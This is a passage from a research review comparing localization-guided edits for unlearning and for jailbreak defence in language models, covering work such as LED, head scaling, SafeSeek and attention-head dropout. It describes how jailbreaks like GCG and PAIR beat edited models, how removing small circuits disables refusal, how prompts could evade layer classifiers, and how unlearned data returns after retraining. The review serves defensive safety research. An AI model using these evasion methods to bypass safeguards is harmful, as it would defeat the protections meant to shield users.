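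Knowing the region made no detectable difference. In 16 comparisons (four unlearning methods, two models and two measures), the known region did better in nine and the wrong region in seven, and every p-value was above 0.3.

Unlearning methods usually train on the model's final output, which might leave too much freedom in how the weights change. So the researchers also trained each MLP block to reproduce the outputs it had before the model learned the unwanted answers. Even with this more direct target, they could train the wrong region to match the earlier model about as well as the right one.

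This probably works because all the neurons in an MLP block write to the same residual stream, so changing one group can cancel what another group writes. Both regions were spread over the whole model, so the experiment shows that individual neurons were interchangeable but doesn't test whether one layer is as good as another.

When the researchers trained the wrong region, the weights that held the unwanted answers didn't change. The model stopped producing those answers because other neurons masked the information. The tests measured only what the model wrote, so they couldn't distinguish masking from removal.

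### Components that change during training

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, offer another reason localization may fail to guide training. Researchers locate the important components before training, but training can change which components are important.

One study used circuit discovery, which looks for a small network of connected components that can reproduce a model's behaviour on a task. Each component was a single weight matrix, such as one of the matrices in an attention head. The researchers located 800 components for a task in Mistral-7B and trained only those. They compared this with training 800 random components, with the same split between attention and MLP, and with training the entire model. In each case, the model also had to maintain its performance on a test of general science questions.

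For arithmetic, training only the located components worked better than training the whole network, but not noticeably better than training random components. Restricting the training may have helped because fewer components could be damaged. None of the three approaches raised arithmetic accuracy above its level before training, so this is a weak test of where to edit to improve a skill.

The researchers then compared two unlearning tasks. One removed stored knowledge about biology, which depends more on MLP blocks. The other removed induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the text, which depends mostly on attention. They measured forgetting as one minus accuracy on the unwanted task, and retention as accuracy on the science questions.

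| Components trained | Biology: forgetting | Biology: retention | Induction: forgetting | Induction: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.685 | 0.467 | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| Random | 0.716 | 0.441 | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Located | 0.736 | 0.457 | 0.955 | 0.367 |

Located components outperformed random ones by about two points on both measures for biology, and by less than one point for induction. Chen and colleagues attribute the larger advantage for biology to the stability of MLP components. When they trained whole models, the important attention components changed much more than the important MLP components, so early localizations became outdated faster for skills than for knowledge.

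If this explanation is right, locating components after training instead of before should help. The researchers trained a full model on arithmetic, found its circuit, and used that circuit to choose which components to train in the original model. This improved accuracy on both arithmetic and the science questions. They also found that located components could outperform random ones when the selected circuit was larger, which would include more of the components that become important later.

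Locating components after training isn't yet a practical way to choose edit sites, because it requires a finished training run. The result suggests that scores can be informative if they identify where training will need to change the model, which may differ from where the model does the task now. The researchers suggest using gradients to estimate those locations in advance.

It isn't clear whether refusal would behave more like stored knowledge or like a skill in these tests. The transplant experiments suggested that refusal depends on MLP weights, but disabling attention heads could also disrupt it.

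### Edits that are hard to undo

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that the kind of localization matters. They agree with Hase and colleagues that causal tracing and similar methods, which score components by their effect on the final output, are often a poor guide to editing. They propose looking instead for the components that first retrieve a fact.

Like Meng and colleagues, they hold that some MLP layers look up a fact about the subject, such as an athlete's sport, and later components extract it to give the answer. Output-based methods tend to find the later components, because these affect the answer most directly. If an edit changes only the extraction, the sport is still in the residual stream, and the model might retrieve it by another route when the question is worded differently.

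To find the lookup layers, the researchers trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. They chose the MLP layers where probe accuracy rose fastest. ITI instead chooses the components with the most accurate probes, but information can remain readable long after the layer that added it. For a broader set of facts, the researchers first found the components that write the answer and then the MLP blocks that feed them most.

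They fine-tuned the chosen components in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to replace the correct facts with false ones. The comparisons included components chosen by causal tracing and random components with the same number of weights. The researchers then checked whether the edits survived two changes:

- They asked about the facts in multiple-choice form, although the training had used sentences to complete. When the task was to change the sports of selected athletes, editing the lookup layers gave the new answer more often than any other method, by more than 40 percentage points.
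- They retrained the edited models on the original facts for half of the athletes and tested the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the forgotten facts after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

A possible explanation comes from probes. The early layers still represented almost all the original sports correctly after edits guided by causal tracing, but far fewer after edits to the lookup layers.

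When the task was to change every athlete in one sport to golf, however, most choices of components worked about equally well. The relearning test was informative for only one task, because relearning was too easy or too hard in the others. Guo and colleagues included random MLP components as a control, but they did not compare the lookup layers with other groups of adjacent layers at a similar depth. So part of the benefit might come from editing early enough in the model, which wouldn't require localizing each set of facts.

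### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in how much the edit can still vary once the researcher has picked the site, and in what the random control holds constant.

| Study | Edit | Random control matches | Result for located sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Veitch, simple edit | Add a fixed vector | Number of heads | Much better |
| Wang and Veitch, optimized edit | Train the added vector | Number of heads | About the same |
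| Eswar and colleagues | Zero the rows | Rows in each layer | Much better |
| Lee and colleagues | Train neurons' output weights | Number of neurons | Same or worse |
| Chen and colleagues | Train weight matrices | Number of components, attention/MLP split | Same for skills, slightly better for knowledge |
| Guo and colleagues | Train weight matrices | Number of weights | More robust on most tasks |

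Edit strength explains much of the pattern. When a researcher zeroes a row, the result depends on what that row already did, so a wrong choice of row can't be corrected afterwards. Training can adjust millions of weights until the output is right, even at a site that previously had little to do with the behaviour. The best evidence for this explanation comes from Wang and Veitch, who changed the edit while keeping the model, the task and the random heads the same.

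A score is also more likely to predict an edit's success when it estimates the effect of that edit. Attribution estimates how much each row contributes to the refusal margin, which is close to estimating the effect of removing the row. A probe's accuracy does not directly measure what training could achieve at a head.

Zeroing random sites harms a model's general abilities, and nothing in the edit corrects for that. The unlearning studies either penalized lost performance during training or compared models at the same level of general performance, so random sites had a better chance of matching located sites there than in the refusal study. The refusal study's layer-matched control is stricter in another way, because it rules out the possibility that the method found the right layers but not the right sites within them.

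Edit strength doesn't explain the large advantage for located sites that Guo and colleagues found with a training edit, but their task and measure of success also differed from those of Lee and colleagues. Guo and colleagues replaced real facts that the models had learned in ordinary training, while Lee and colleagues removed invented facts that they had planted in scattered neurons. A model may have a lookup stage for the real facts but not for the planted ones. Guo and colleagues also tested whether an edit survived new question formats and retraining. On the original prompts, an edit that only masks information can do as well as one that removes it.

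The difference between masking and removal probably matters for jailbreaks, which often put a familiar request in an unfamiliar form. If training at a random site makes a model refuse only the prompts used in training, the model may pass an ordinary refusal test but fail against a new attack. None of these studies tested this, so editing located sites could still repair jailbreaks better than editing random sites, even where ordinary refusal tests show no advantage.

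## Models with knowledge planted at known weights

Nobody knows where an ordinary language model stores anything, so a localization can't be checked against the true location. *LACUNA* argues that checking whether a second attribution method picks the same weights is circular, because the two methods could agree and both be wrong.

Researchers can avoid the circularity by planting the knowledge themselves. They choose some weights, then train the model on new information while letting only those weights change. Lee and colleagues used this design to compare unlearning at the right and wrong neurons. Other studies have used it to test whether localization methods can find the right weights, and whether edits there are harder to undo.

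### Finding a planted sentence

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, planted 156 sentences about things that became well known in 2021 in models trained on older text. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of the model, picked 0.1% or 1% of its MLP neurons at random, and trained only those neurons' output weights until the model had memorized the sentence. They ran five localization methods and measured recall, the share of the planted neurons that each method found.

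All five methods did far better than chance. The best was Hard Concrete, which learns to switch off as many neurons as it can while the model still reproduces the sentence. When the knowledge was planted in 0.1% of neurons and Hard Concrete was allowed to pick 0.5% of the neurons in each layer, it found more than 80% of the planted neurons in three of the four models. Random picks would find about 0.5% of them.

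These recall figures may be slightly too low because some of the neurons counted as missed may store nothing. Planting guarantees that the model learned the sentence inside the chosen region, but not that it used every neuron there.

In a second test, the researchers used text that the models had memorized in ordinary training, so nobody knows where in the network it is stored. They silenced the neurons that each method picked and measured how many tokens the model still got right, both in the target text and in other memorized texts. The table shows the change in accuracy for Pythia-6.9B, in percentage points. IG stands for integrated gradients.

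| Neurons silenced | Target text | Other memorized texts |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete, 0.1% | −29.2 | −3.8 |
| Hard Concrete, 0.5% | −57.7 | −14.7 |
| IG, 0.1% | −16.9 | −2.3 |
| IG, 0.5% | −32.3 | −4.9 |
| Random, 0.5% | −0.2 | −0.2 |

IG seems to damage the other texts less, but in this model that is mainly because it erases less of the target. Silencing 0.5% of neurons with IG affected both the target and the other texts about as much as silencing 0.1% with Hard Concrete.

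The five methods ranked in about the same order in both tests. This is reassuring because software localization techniques ranked differently on artificial faults than on real ones. The agreement also suggests that better localization leads to better edits when the edit only silences neurons.

Some of the collateral damage may be unavoidable. Silencing the neurons for one postal address often damaged the model's memory of other addresses, and something similar happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Either Hard Concrete is imprecise, or the model stores related texts in the same neurons, in which case no method could find neurons specific to one text.

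### Planting personal data

*LACUNA* tests whether unlearning methods change the weights that hold the unwanted information. Its researchers continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on ordinary text mixed with personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap. All weights were eligible except those in the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two transformer layers.

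Training on ordinary text could change any weight, but training on text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group. The models' scores on general benchmarks barely changed. When the researchers tried regions of 1% or 2%, neither model memorized enough of the data to be useful.

The researchers then chose people whose details the models had memorized. For each of four kinds of detail (email address, birth city, phone number and driver's license), they selected 100 people from three of the groups for the model to forget and 100 from the other three for it to remember. The details to be forgotten therefore lay in a known 15% of the eligible weights.

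### Localization precision as ROC AUC

To measure whether an edit targets the planted weights, the researchers give each weight a score s, such as the size of its change during unlearning. They then calculate the ROC AUC, the area under a "receiver operating characteristic" curve. The curve plots the share of planted weights that score above a cut-off against the share of other weights that do, for every possible cut-off. The area equals the chance that a random planted weight scores higher than a random other weight, with ties counting as half:

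AUC = P(s planted > s other) + ½ P(s planted = s other)

Suppose two planted weights change by 0.9 and 0.4, and three other weights change by 0.5, 0.1 and 0. Pairing each planted weight with each of the other three gives six pairs. The planted weight changed more in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6 = 0.83. An AUC of 1 means that every planted weight changed more than every other weight, and an edit that ignores location would get 0.5. The AUC doesn't require a cut-off or depend on how many weights are planted.

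The researchers tried several kinds of score. Some measure how much a weight changed, and others measure whether that change reversed the change made during planting. The researchers report the highest AUC from any applicable score, which favours the methods under test.

### Forgetting without precise localization

The researchers tested three existing methods. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, edits MLP matrices in a few early-to-middle layers. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to train. SimNPO trains the model against the unwanted answers without localizing anything. For comparison, they built OracleGrad, which is given the locations of the planted weights and trains only those weights. These are the results for email addresses in the 1B model.

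| Method | Tokens still right, details to forget | Tokens right, details to remember | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | 0.915 |

SimNPO's AUC was between 0.512 and 0.516 for all four kinds of detail in both models, even where the model forgot almost everything. After SimNPO, for example, the 1B model got only 1.7% of the tokens in phone numbers right. An AUC near 0.5 means that SimNPO changed the planted weights about as much as the others. OracleGrad's AUC probably fell short of 1 because some planted weights didn't change at all.

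The test disadvantages methods that choose whole modules, because the researchers scattered the planted weights at random. Every eligible matrix contains about the same share of them, so no module is a better choice than another. AlphaEdit and MemFlex were no more precise within the modules they edited, but their low scores are weak evidence about whether they could find knowledge that ordinary training had concentrated in certain layers.

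OracleGrad also did less damage to general ability. In the 7B model, SimNPO lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 25 to 31 percentage points, while OracleGrad lowered them by at most 1.5. But OracleGrad had a built-in advantage in preserving the other people's details, because those were in weights it couldn't change.

### Whether the forgotten details come back

The researchers then briefly retrained the edited models on details of people who were in neither set, and repeatedly asked them about the 100 people they were supposed to have forgotten. Many email addresses came back after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and the fewest after OracleGrad.

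The exceptions were that SimNPO and OracleGrad were equally resistant for phone numbers and driver's licenses, and that MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the 7B model. The 7B model leaked less in general, though the researchers say this may only mean their test was too weak for it.

The retraining data didn't include the forgotten details, so a license number that the retrained model outputs almost certainly survived the edit. Email addresses are more predictable, and a model given many attempts might guess some of them. OracleGrad's advantage over SimNPO disappears for the two kinds of detail that are hardest to guess, so the case for precise localization is weaker than the email results suggest.

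OracleGrad and SimNPO differ in both where and how they train the model. A cleaner test would apply OracleGrad's training to the wrong weights and check whether more details came back. Lee and colleagues found no detectable benefit from training the right region, but they didn't test relearning, so location may still affect how long the forgetting lasts.

### Why location could affect durability

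An edit to a weight can survive later training on new text, plausibly because each update to the weight is proportional to the activation it multiplies. If that activation is near zero throughout the new text, the weight hardly changes.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, used this idea to predict which edits would last in models without planted knowledge. They score an edit by how closely its changes line up with weights that matter more for the unwanted text than for the text to keep:

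score = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

D holds the squared change to each weight, and cos is the cosine similarity, which measures alignment regardless of size. F is the size of each weight multiplied by the ratio of its input activation on the unwanted text to its input activation on the text to keep. R uses the inverse ratio.

Across 30 edited models, this score had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the amount of forgotten text that came back after retraining, compared with −0.36 for the total distance the weights had moved. Without the models edited by the researchers' own method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. The location of an edit therefore predicted its durability much better than its size did. However, the score mostly separates edits that set selected weights to zero from edits that train many weights a little, and it is much worse at ranking the training methods against each other.

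Their own method zeroes the weights selected by the score. They tested it on Qwen2.5-14B with questions about cyberattacks, a more safety-relevant case, and compared it with RMU, which trains a model to scramble its activations on an unwanted topic. RMU lowered accuracy on these questions from 58.3% to 47.9%, but retraining on harmless data raised it to 55.2%. The new method lowered accuracy to 42.9%, and it was 41.7% after retraining. However, the new method also lowered MMLU accuracy from 78.8% to 66.8%, while RMU barely changed it.

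In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained small two-layer networks to recognize logical rules that can be read from patterns in the weights. Two common unlearning methods made only shallow edits, which stopped a network from recognizing one rule but left the direction of that rule's weight pattern almost unchanged. Retraining only on other rules then restored the missing rule in 46% of runs after one unlearning method and 83% after the other. During this retraining, the weights mostly moved straight back towards their original values.

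Developers can also choose the location in advance. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (*Beyond Data Filtering*, 2025) trained a 254-million-weight model on Wikipedia while directing what it learned about biology into a few reserved attention heads and MLP neurons. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. Restoring the model's original performance on biology then took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million after RMU. Models trained without the biology articles needed 85 to 92 million, so removing the reserved weights was about as hard to reverse as leaving out the articles. This is strong evidence that removal at a known site can last, but it doesn't help a developer find a fault in an already trained model.

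### From planted facts to refusal

A model's outputs don't show whether an edit removed something or only masked it, and this is the finding that carries over best to safety. A masked safety failure might return only when a customer fine-tunes the model on harmless data, so a safety edit should be tested both before and after such fine-tuning.

The finding that correct localization makes an edit last is harder to apply to refusal, because it assumes that there is a correct location. A planted phone number has a known region and one right answer, but refusal must work on an unlimited range of prompts, and researchers have produced it by editing sets of weights that barely overlap. If refusal has no single location, there is no correct set of weights to use in calculating an AUC. *LACUNA* itself cautions that ordinary models may not store even facts in very localized ways.

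Unlearning removes knowledge, while a safety repair usually has to strengthen a behaviour that is too weak. The planted-knowledge results therefore probably apply better to edits that remove dangerous knowledge than to edits that teach a model to refuse. For a closer test, researchers could train chosen weights to make the model refuse an invented category of request, find prompts that get past this refusal, and compare repairs at those weights with repairs elsewhere.

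### Knowledge that shares structure

Even a perfectly located edit can damage knowledge the model should keep if that knowledge shares structure with the target. To test this, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six models using Shilov and colleagues' method for different fractions of the training run. The models therefore differed in how separate their internal representations of biology were from those of other subjects. They left the reserved weights in place and applied three ordinary unlearning methods that used no information about where the biology was.

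Under two of the methods, the models with the most separation lost about a quarter as much performance on other subjects as the model with the least, at the same level of forgetting. Under the third, the loss was only 1.3 times smaller, and the error ranges overlapped. The researchers acknowledge that their training may have changed other properties of the models. One of these is likely where knowledge is stored, since the same training concentrates biology knowledge in a few components.

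For refusal, the equivalent damage would be over-refusal or less helpful answers. The same edit could do more damage in one model than in another, depending on how much refusal and helpfulness rely on the same components. A localization score for refusal alone doesn't measure that overlap.

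## Jailbreak defences that edit chosen layers or heads

Several groups have built jailbreak defences that locate parts of a network and then edit them. Researchers need to compare such a defence with edits to other parts of the network, and to test it by having attackers search for new prompts against the edited model. Without the second test, the edit may block only the prompts attackers had already found.

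### Editing early layers to correct late ones

DINM, a method from 2024, looks for "toxic regions" that promote harmful answers and edits them directly. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, argue that this can't remove all the harmful knowledge in those regions, because nobody can list every prompt that might bring it out. Their own method, LED, edits different layers from the ones where the failure appears. It has three steps:

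1. Find the "safety layers". The researchers delete runs of adjacent layers, up to half the model, and check whether the shortened model answers harmful requests. They count how often each layer belongs to a run whose deletion produces a harmful answer, and select the layers with the highest counts.
2. Find the "toxic layers". While the model answers a jailbreak, they decode each layer's activations into scores for the next token, as if that layer were the last. They divide the score of the harmful answer's token by the highest score of any token, and select layers where this ratio averages more than 0.5.
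3. Train the safety layers, plus a few extra layers, until the activations of every toxic layer decode to a refusal.

In Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, the safety layers were 2–6 and the toxic layers were 29–31. The toxic layers only set the target for training, and their weights don't change. The researchers also edited three extra layers, 13–15, to involve more of the network in refusal. So three of the eight edited layers in Mistral-7B and three of the six in Llama-2-7B did not come from the localization.

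LED cut the average success rate of five automated attacks from 97% to 11% in Mistral and from 21% to under 1% in Llama-2. Zhao and colleagues also tried editing other layers in Mistral. The table shows their results, averaged over four of the attacks, along with scores on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness in conversation.

| Layers edited | Average attack success | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 7.26 |
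| 4 | 21% | 6.94 |
| 13 | 25% | 7.13 |
| 26 | 87% | 7.04 |
| 2–9 | 9% | 6.64 |
| 2–6 and 13–15 | 11% | 7.08 |
| 2–6 and 26–28 | 24% | 6.78 |

The choice of layer matters, since the edit barely worked at layer 26. The deletion counts, which were high for early layers and close to zero for late ones, roughly matched this result. But editing layer 13, which was not among the five safety layers, worked nearly as well as editing layer 4 and harmed helpfulness less. Layer 26 was also at a disadvantage whatever its role in refusal, because only two layers separate it from the first target layer. The test covered three single layers and no randomly chosen ones, so it can distinguish a good region from a bad one but gives little evidence about which layer to choose within the good region.

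Another comparison suggests that much of LED's benefit comes from its training target. Training LoRA weights throughout Mistral on the same data, with only the model's final output as the target, lowered average attack success over the five attacks to 48%. Training LoRA weights only in the safety layers had little effect on the success rate of any attack but one. The located layers therefore worked well for LED's edit but not for this more ordinary training.

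Zhao and colleagues did not measure over-refusal with a benchmark, but they attribute the low helpfulness score for layers 2–9 to the model becoming too sensitive to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They also don't say whether the attacks searched for new prompts against the edited models.

### Strengthening heads and neurons by scaling

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, strengthen chosen components without any training. They start with 51 pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as a request to make a bomb and a request to make a model, and use them to find three kinds of component:

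- Detection heads pay more attention to the changed word when it is harmful. Their score is the difference in attention between the two prompts.
- Refusal heads push the residual stream towards refusal while the model writes its answer. Their score is the average of output · d, where d is the difference between average activations during refusals and during helpful answers.
- Safety neurons are MLP neurons with a high score on the same measure as refusal heads.

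The edit doubles the output weights of the top 3% of each kind of head and multiplies those of the top 1% of neurons by 1.5. For each of six models, the researchers kept the combination of components that had worked best in their attack tests, which probably inflates the results a little.

They then reran an automated attack called GCG on the edited models, so that it could find prompts suited to the new weights. Most studies of this kind omit this step. The table compares the result with the best result on the earlier attack prompts, and shows how often each model refused harmless prompts that sound alarming.

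| Model | Attack success, original model | Edited model, earlier prompts | Edited model, new prompts | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 28% | 1% | 2% | 38.8% | 45.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 45% | 5% | 13% | 69.4% | 64.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 13% | 38% | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| Guanaco-7B | 94% | 55% | 82% | 19.7% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73% | 11% | 30% | 18.8% | 28.0% |
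| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% | 17% | 26.1% | 35.9% |

The edit cut average attack success from 58% to 14% on the earlier prompts, but only to 30% on the new ones. (The paper gives both 17% and 11% for Qwen3, and only 17% fits its overall average.) The defence still helps against an attacker who can adapt, but testing it on the earlier prompts alone would have overstated its benefit by more than half.

The defence was much weaker against PAIR, an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request. PAIR succeeded 66% of the time on the edited Mistral, 80% on Qwen2.5 and 94% on Guanaco. On Qwen3, however, PAIR's success rate fell from 52% to 6%.

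Mistral went from refusing about a third of the harmless prompts to nearly half, although Chu and colleagues describe the increases in over-refusal as modest. Accuracy on four standard benchmarks fell by an average of 2.0 points, calculated from the published scores, though the paper's abstract gives 1.7. Qwen2.5 lost the most, about 4 points.

The researchers removed random components as a control, but never tried the scaling edit on random heads or neurons. Removing detection heads or safety neurons sharply reduced the refusal heads' push towards refusal, while removing random components hardly changed it. This is evidence that the located components normally support refusal, but it doesn't show that doubling the output of other heads would have worked less well.

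Their results also allow a rough check on whether causal evidence predicts how much an edit helps. For each pair of prompts, they patched the detection heads' output from the harmless prompt into the run on the harmful one, and measured how much this reduced the difference in the refusal heads' output between the two prompts. Patching removed 31% of the difference in Guanaco, but doubling the detection heads' output cut GCG's success rate by only 2 percentage points. In Llama-3, patching removed under 1% of the difference, yet doubling the output cut the success rate by 25 points. Across the six models, the rank correlation between the patching effect and the benefit of doubling is only about 0.2. Six models are very few, and this compares models rather than sites within a model, but the result gives little support for using patching to predict where scaling heads' output will work.

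A localization score also doesn't determine how strong an edit should be. In Llama-2, doubling the output of both kinds of head held GCG's success rate to 15%, but tripling it raised the rate to 95%, far higher than with no edit. Combining effective edits can also weaken the defence. In Llama-3, scaling both kinds of head cut the success rate of another attack, ADV-LLM, from 86% to 11%, but scaling the safety neurons as well raised it to 73%. Similarly, in the transplant experiments, adding another aligned block sometimes lowered refusal.

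SmoothLLM, a defence that doesn't locate any components, did about as well as scaling in one comparison. It runs the model on several slightly altered copies of each prompt and combines the results. On three of the models, it cut GCG's average success rate to 3%, compared with 2% for scaling. However, SmoothLLM multiplies the computation for each answer by about six, while scaling adds none after the weights are edited.

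### Training only a located circuit

SafeSeek, by Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, learns which components to select instead of scoring them one at a time. Every attention head and neuron gets a switch that is either on or off:

switch = 1 if sigmoid(z) > 0.5, otherwise 0

Training adjusts z for each component. A small change in z usually doesn't change the switch, so the switch has no useful gradient. The method therefore treats the step from sigmoid(z) to the switch as if it had a slope of 1. For safety, the method learns two sets of switches together. One selects a small circuit that refuses harmful requests, and the other keeps as much of the network as possible while making the network comply with them. A penalty discourages overlap between the two sets.

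Removing 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 0.8% to 96.9% and lowered its accuracy on MMLU from 69.7% to 64.2%. When the method could select only neurons, removing 0.32% of them had almost the same effect on refusal. When limited to heads, it removed 8.9% of them, but the model answered only 60% of harmful requests. Different sets of components can therefore be necessary for refusal in the same model, depending on which types of component the search can select.

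Yu and colleagues also switched off more than 98% of the heads and neurons, keeping only a small refusal circuit. The remaining network gave no harmful answers, which they take as proof that the circuit is sufficient for refusal. But a network that can't write coherent text would also give no harmful answers, and they don't report whether this one could still answer harmless questions. They recognize the same problem in another experiment, where a version of the method seemed to remove a backdoor perfectly but also cut accuracy on maths problems to zero.

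The repair method built on SafeSeek trains only the weights in the located circuit. The researchers tested it in two situations, neither of which involved making a model more resistant to jailbreaks:

- To remove a backdoor from Llama-3.1-8B, they trained the backdoor's circuit on clean data. The success rate of the hidden trigger fell from 100% to 0%, but ordinary LoRA training also brought it to 0%. The benefit was that 98% of the weights stayed as they were.
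- To see whether safety survives further training, they trained the model to be more helpful. The share of harmful prompts that got a harmless response fell from 94.5% to 93.8% with circuit training and to 89.8% with LoRA.

The second result is harder to interpret because the paper's method section describes training only the safety circuit, but its abstract describes leaving that circuit out of training. If the method section is right, safety may have survived because training changed so few weights, and a random circuit of the same size might have done just as well. The researchers did not test a random circuit, measure over-refusal or attack the trained models.

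### Skipping the layers where a jailbreak is readable

In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) choose which layers to skip for each new prompt. They first collect each layer's activations on known jailbreaks and harmless prompts. They then reduce these activations to 20 numbers per prompt using tensor decomposition, which looks for patterns shared across prompts, token positions and activation dimensions. For each layer, they train a classifier to recognize jailbreaks from these numbers. The model skips every layer whose classifier puts the probability of a jailbreak above 0.7.

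This localization relies entirely on readability, which the researchers acknowledge isn't evidence that a layer causes jailbreaks.

The experiment tested the defence on a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose refusal training had been undone, so that existing safeguards wouldn't obscure the defence's effect. It used 100 jailbreaks and 100 harmless prompts, and compared skipping whole layers with skipping only attention blocks.

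| Part skipped | Jailbreaks stopped | Harmless prompts with disrupted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | 78 | 6 |
| Attention only | 61 | 8 |

Kadali and Papalexakis conclude that whole layers account for more of the computation behind a jailbreak than attention does. This fits the transplant experiments, where MLP weights accounted for most of the refusal. But skipping a whole layer removes far more computation than skipping its attention block, and the two versions used different classifiers, so they may have skipped different layers. They also don't report how many of the 100 jailbreaks would have succeeded with nothing skipped.

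A bigger problem is that the researchers counted garbled or cut-off answers to jailbreaks as successes. The defence could therefore succeed even if it didn't matter which layers were skipped, because the classifiers could recognize a jailbreak and the loss of any several layers could garble the answer. Skipping the same number of randomly chosen layers on the same prompts would test this, but the study didn't include that control. If random layers worked equally well, the useful part of the system would be the classifiers, and it would be simpler to have the model refuse whenever they detect a jailbreak.

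All the jailbreaks were ordinary written prompts, such as role-play instructions, and none came from an automated search against the defended model. Most of the 22 that still succeeded gave the model a persona and reinforced it throughout the prompt. The researchers also note that an attack could escape detection by spreading its influence over many layers, so that no single classifier reaches the 0.7 threshold. An attacker who knew about the threshold could design prompts to do this.

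### Spreading safety over more heads

If a few heads carry most of a model's safety, a developer could strengthen them, or could treat the concentration itself as the fault. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, take the second view. They score each head by how much its output o at the prompt's last token lies along the refusal direction r:

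score = |o · r| / ‖r‖

Removing the highest-scoring heads made four chat models answer harmful requests. Most of these heads were in the middle and later layers, whereas Zhou and colleagues found their most important head in layer 2. Different scoring methods may explain this, since an early head that detects harm can be essential to refusal without writing along the refusal direction.

Jailbreak prompts also produced lower total scores for the top eight heads than plain harmful requests did, and different attacks weakened different heads. Huang and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks work by getting around a few critical heads. However, the scores only measure activations, and the researchers did not test whether restoring these heads during a jailbreak brought back refusal.

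Their defence is a form of dropout. They fine-tune the model on its own responses to 256 harmful instructions while switching off a random half of the attention heads at each step, so the model can't rely on any particular head to refuse. They also train it on harmless instructions with all heads on, to preserve its other abilities. They considered applying dropout only in the layers that seemed most important for safety, but applied it in every layer because the important layers might differ in another model.

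The table shows average success rates for four automated attacks, and refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, the set of alarming but harmless prompts.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 72% | 0.2% | 79.1% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 94% | 0.3% | 62.6% | 60.2% |
| Qwen-7B | 95% | 1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 94% | 8% | 14.5% | 13.3% |

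Most scores on seven tests of general ability changed by less than two points. Based on reported results, this defence best combines safety with preserving general ability, and it is also the only one of these defences that doesn't use localization to decide where to edit.

It isn't clear that spreading safety over more heads caused the improvement. The researchers didn't run the same fine-tuning without dropout, so extra safety training alone might account for much of it. They show that the trained models keep refusing after losing many of their top-scoring heads, but dropout trains a model to cope with missing heads, so this result was likely even if it is unrelated to resisting jailbreaks. They also don't specify whether the attacks searched for new prompts against the trained models.

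If the method works as intended, it makes later localized repairs harder, because refusal then depends on more heads and editing any one of them has less effect.

### A small repair with 17 heads

An exploratory test from August 2026 compared a localization score with the effects of editing individual components. One researcher ran it, the main test had only 36 questions, and it concerned bad medical advice rather than jailbreaks.

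The researcher ran the original Qwen2.5-7B alongside a version that had learned to give dangerous medical advice through fine-tuning. The researcher divided the model into 784 attention heads and 224 groups of MLP neurons, then took the 200 components that fine-tuning had changed most and copied their activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one, one component at a time. A greedy search then combined the most helpful components and stopped at 17 heads, all in layers 12–19.

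With those 17 heads patched, the bad model gave safe answers to 27 of the 36 questions, up from 3, and its unsafe answers fell from 29 to 1. The original model gave 30 safe answers. Putting three examples of safe answers in the prompt instead produced 23 safe answers but left 9 unsafe ones.

On a multiple-choice test, the chosen heads moved the model towards safe answers about five times as far as 17 random components did. But they also raised its score on unrelated science questions, which the random components barely affected, so part of the gain may not be specific to medical advice. There was no comparison with random components for the written answers, which are the stronger evidence.

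How much fine-tuning had changed a component did not usefully predict whether patching it would help (rank correlation −0.17). The search worked because it scored components by trying the edit itself. This is a sensible way to find good sites, but it requires a copy of the model that is still safe, and this version of the repair requires running both models at once.

In a separate experiment on personality traits such as flattering the user, the researcher found that probes detected a trait best around layers 20–21, but damage affected the trait most about six layers earlier. For agreeableness and risk-seeking, damage never hurt the trait more than it hurt general ability, so the evidence for this gap comes mainly from flattery.

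### Controls in each study

None of the five groups measured how well localization scores predict the success of edits at different sites, though LED came closest by comparing early, middle and late layers. None tested its defence at random sites, whereas Deng and colleagues did so with their head-based defence and Eswar and colleagues with their zeroed rows. Only the small medical test compared a score with edit success for individual components, and the score did not predict success.

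| Method | Same edit at other chosen sites | Same edit at random sites | New attack search against the edited model | Over-refusal benchmark | Scores compared with edit success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LED | Yes, six choices of layers | No | Not specified | No | Only roughly, by region |
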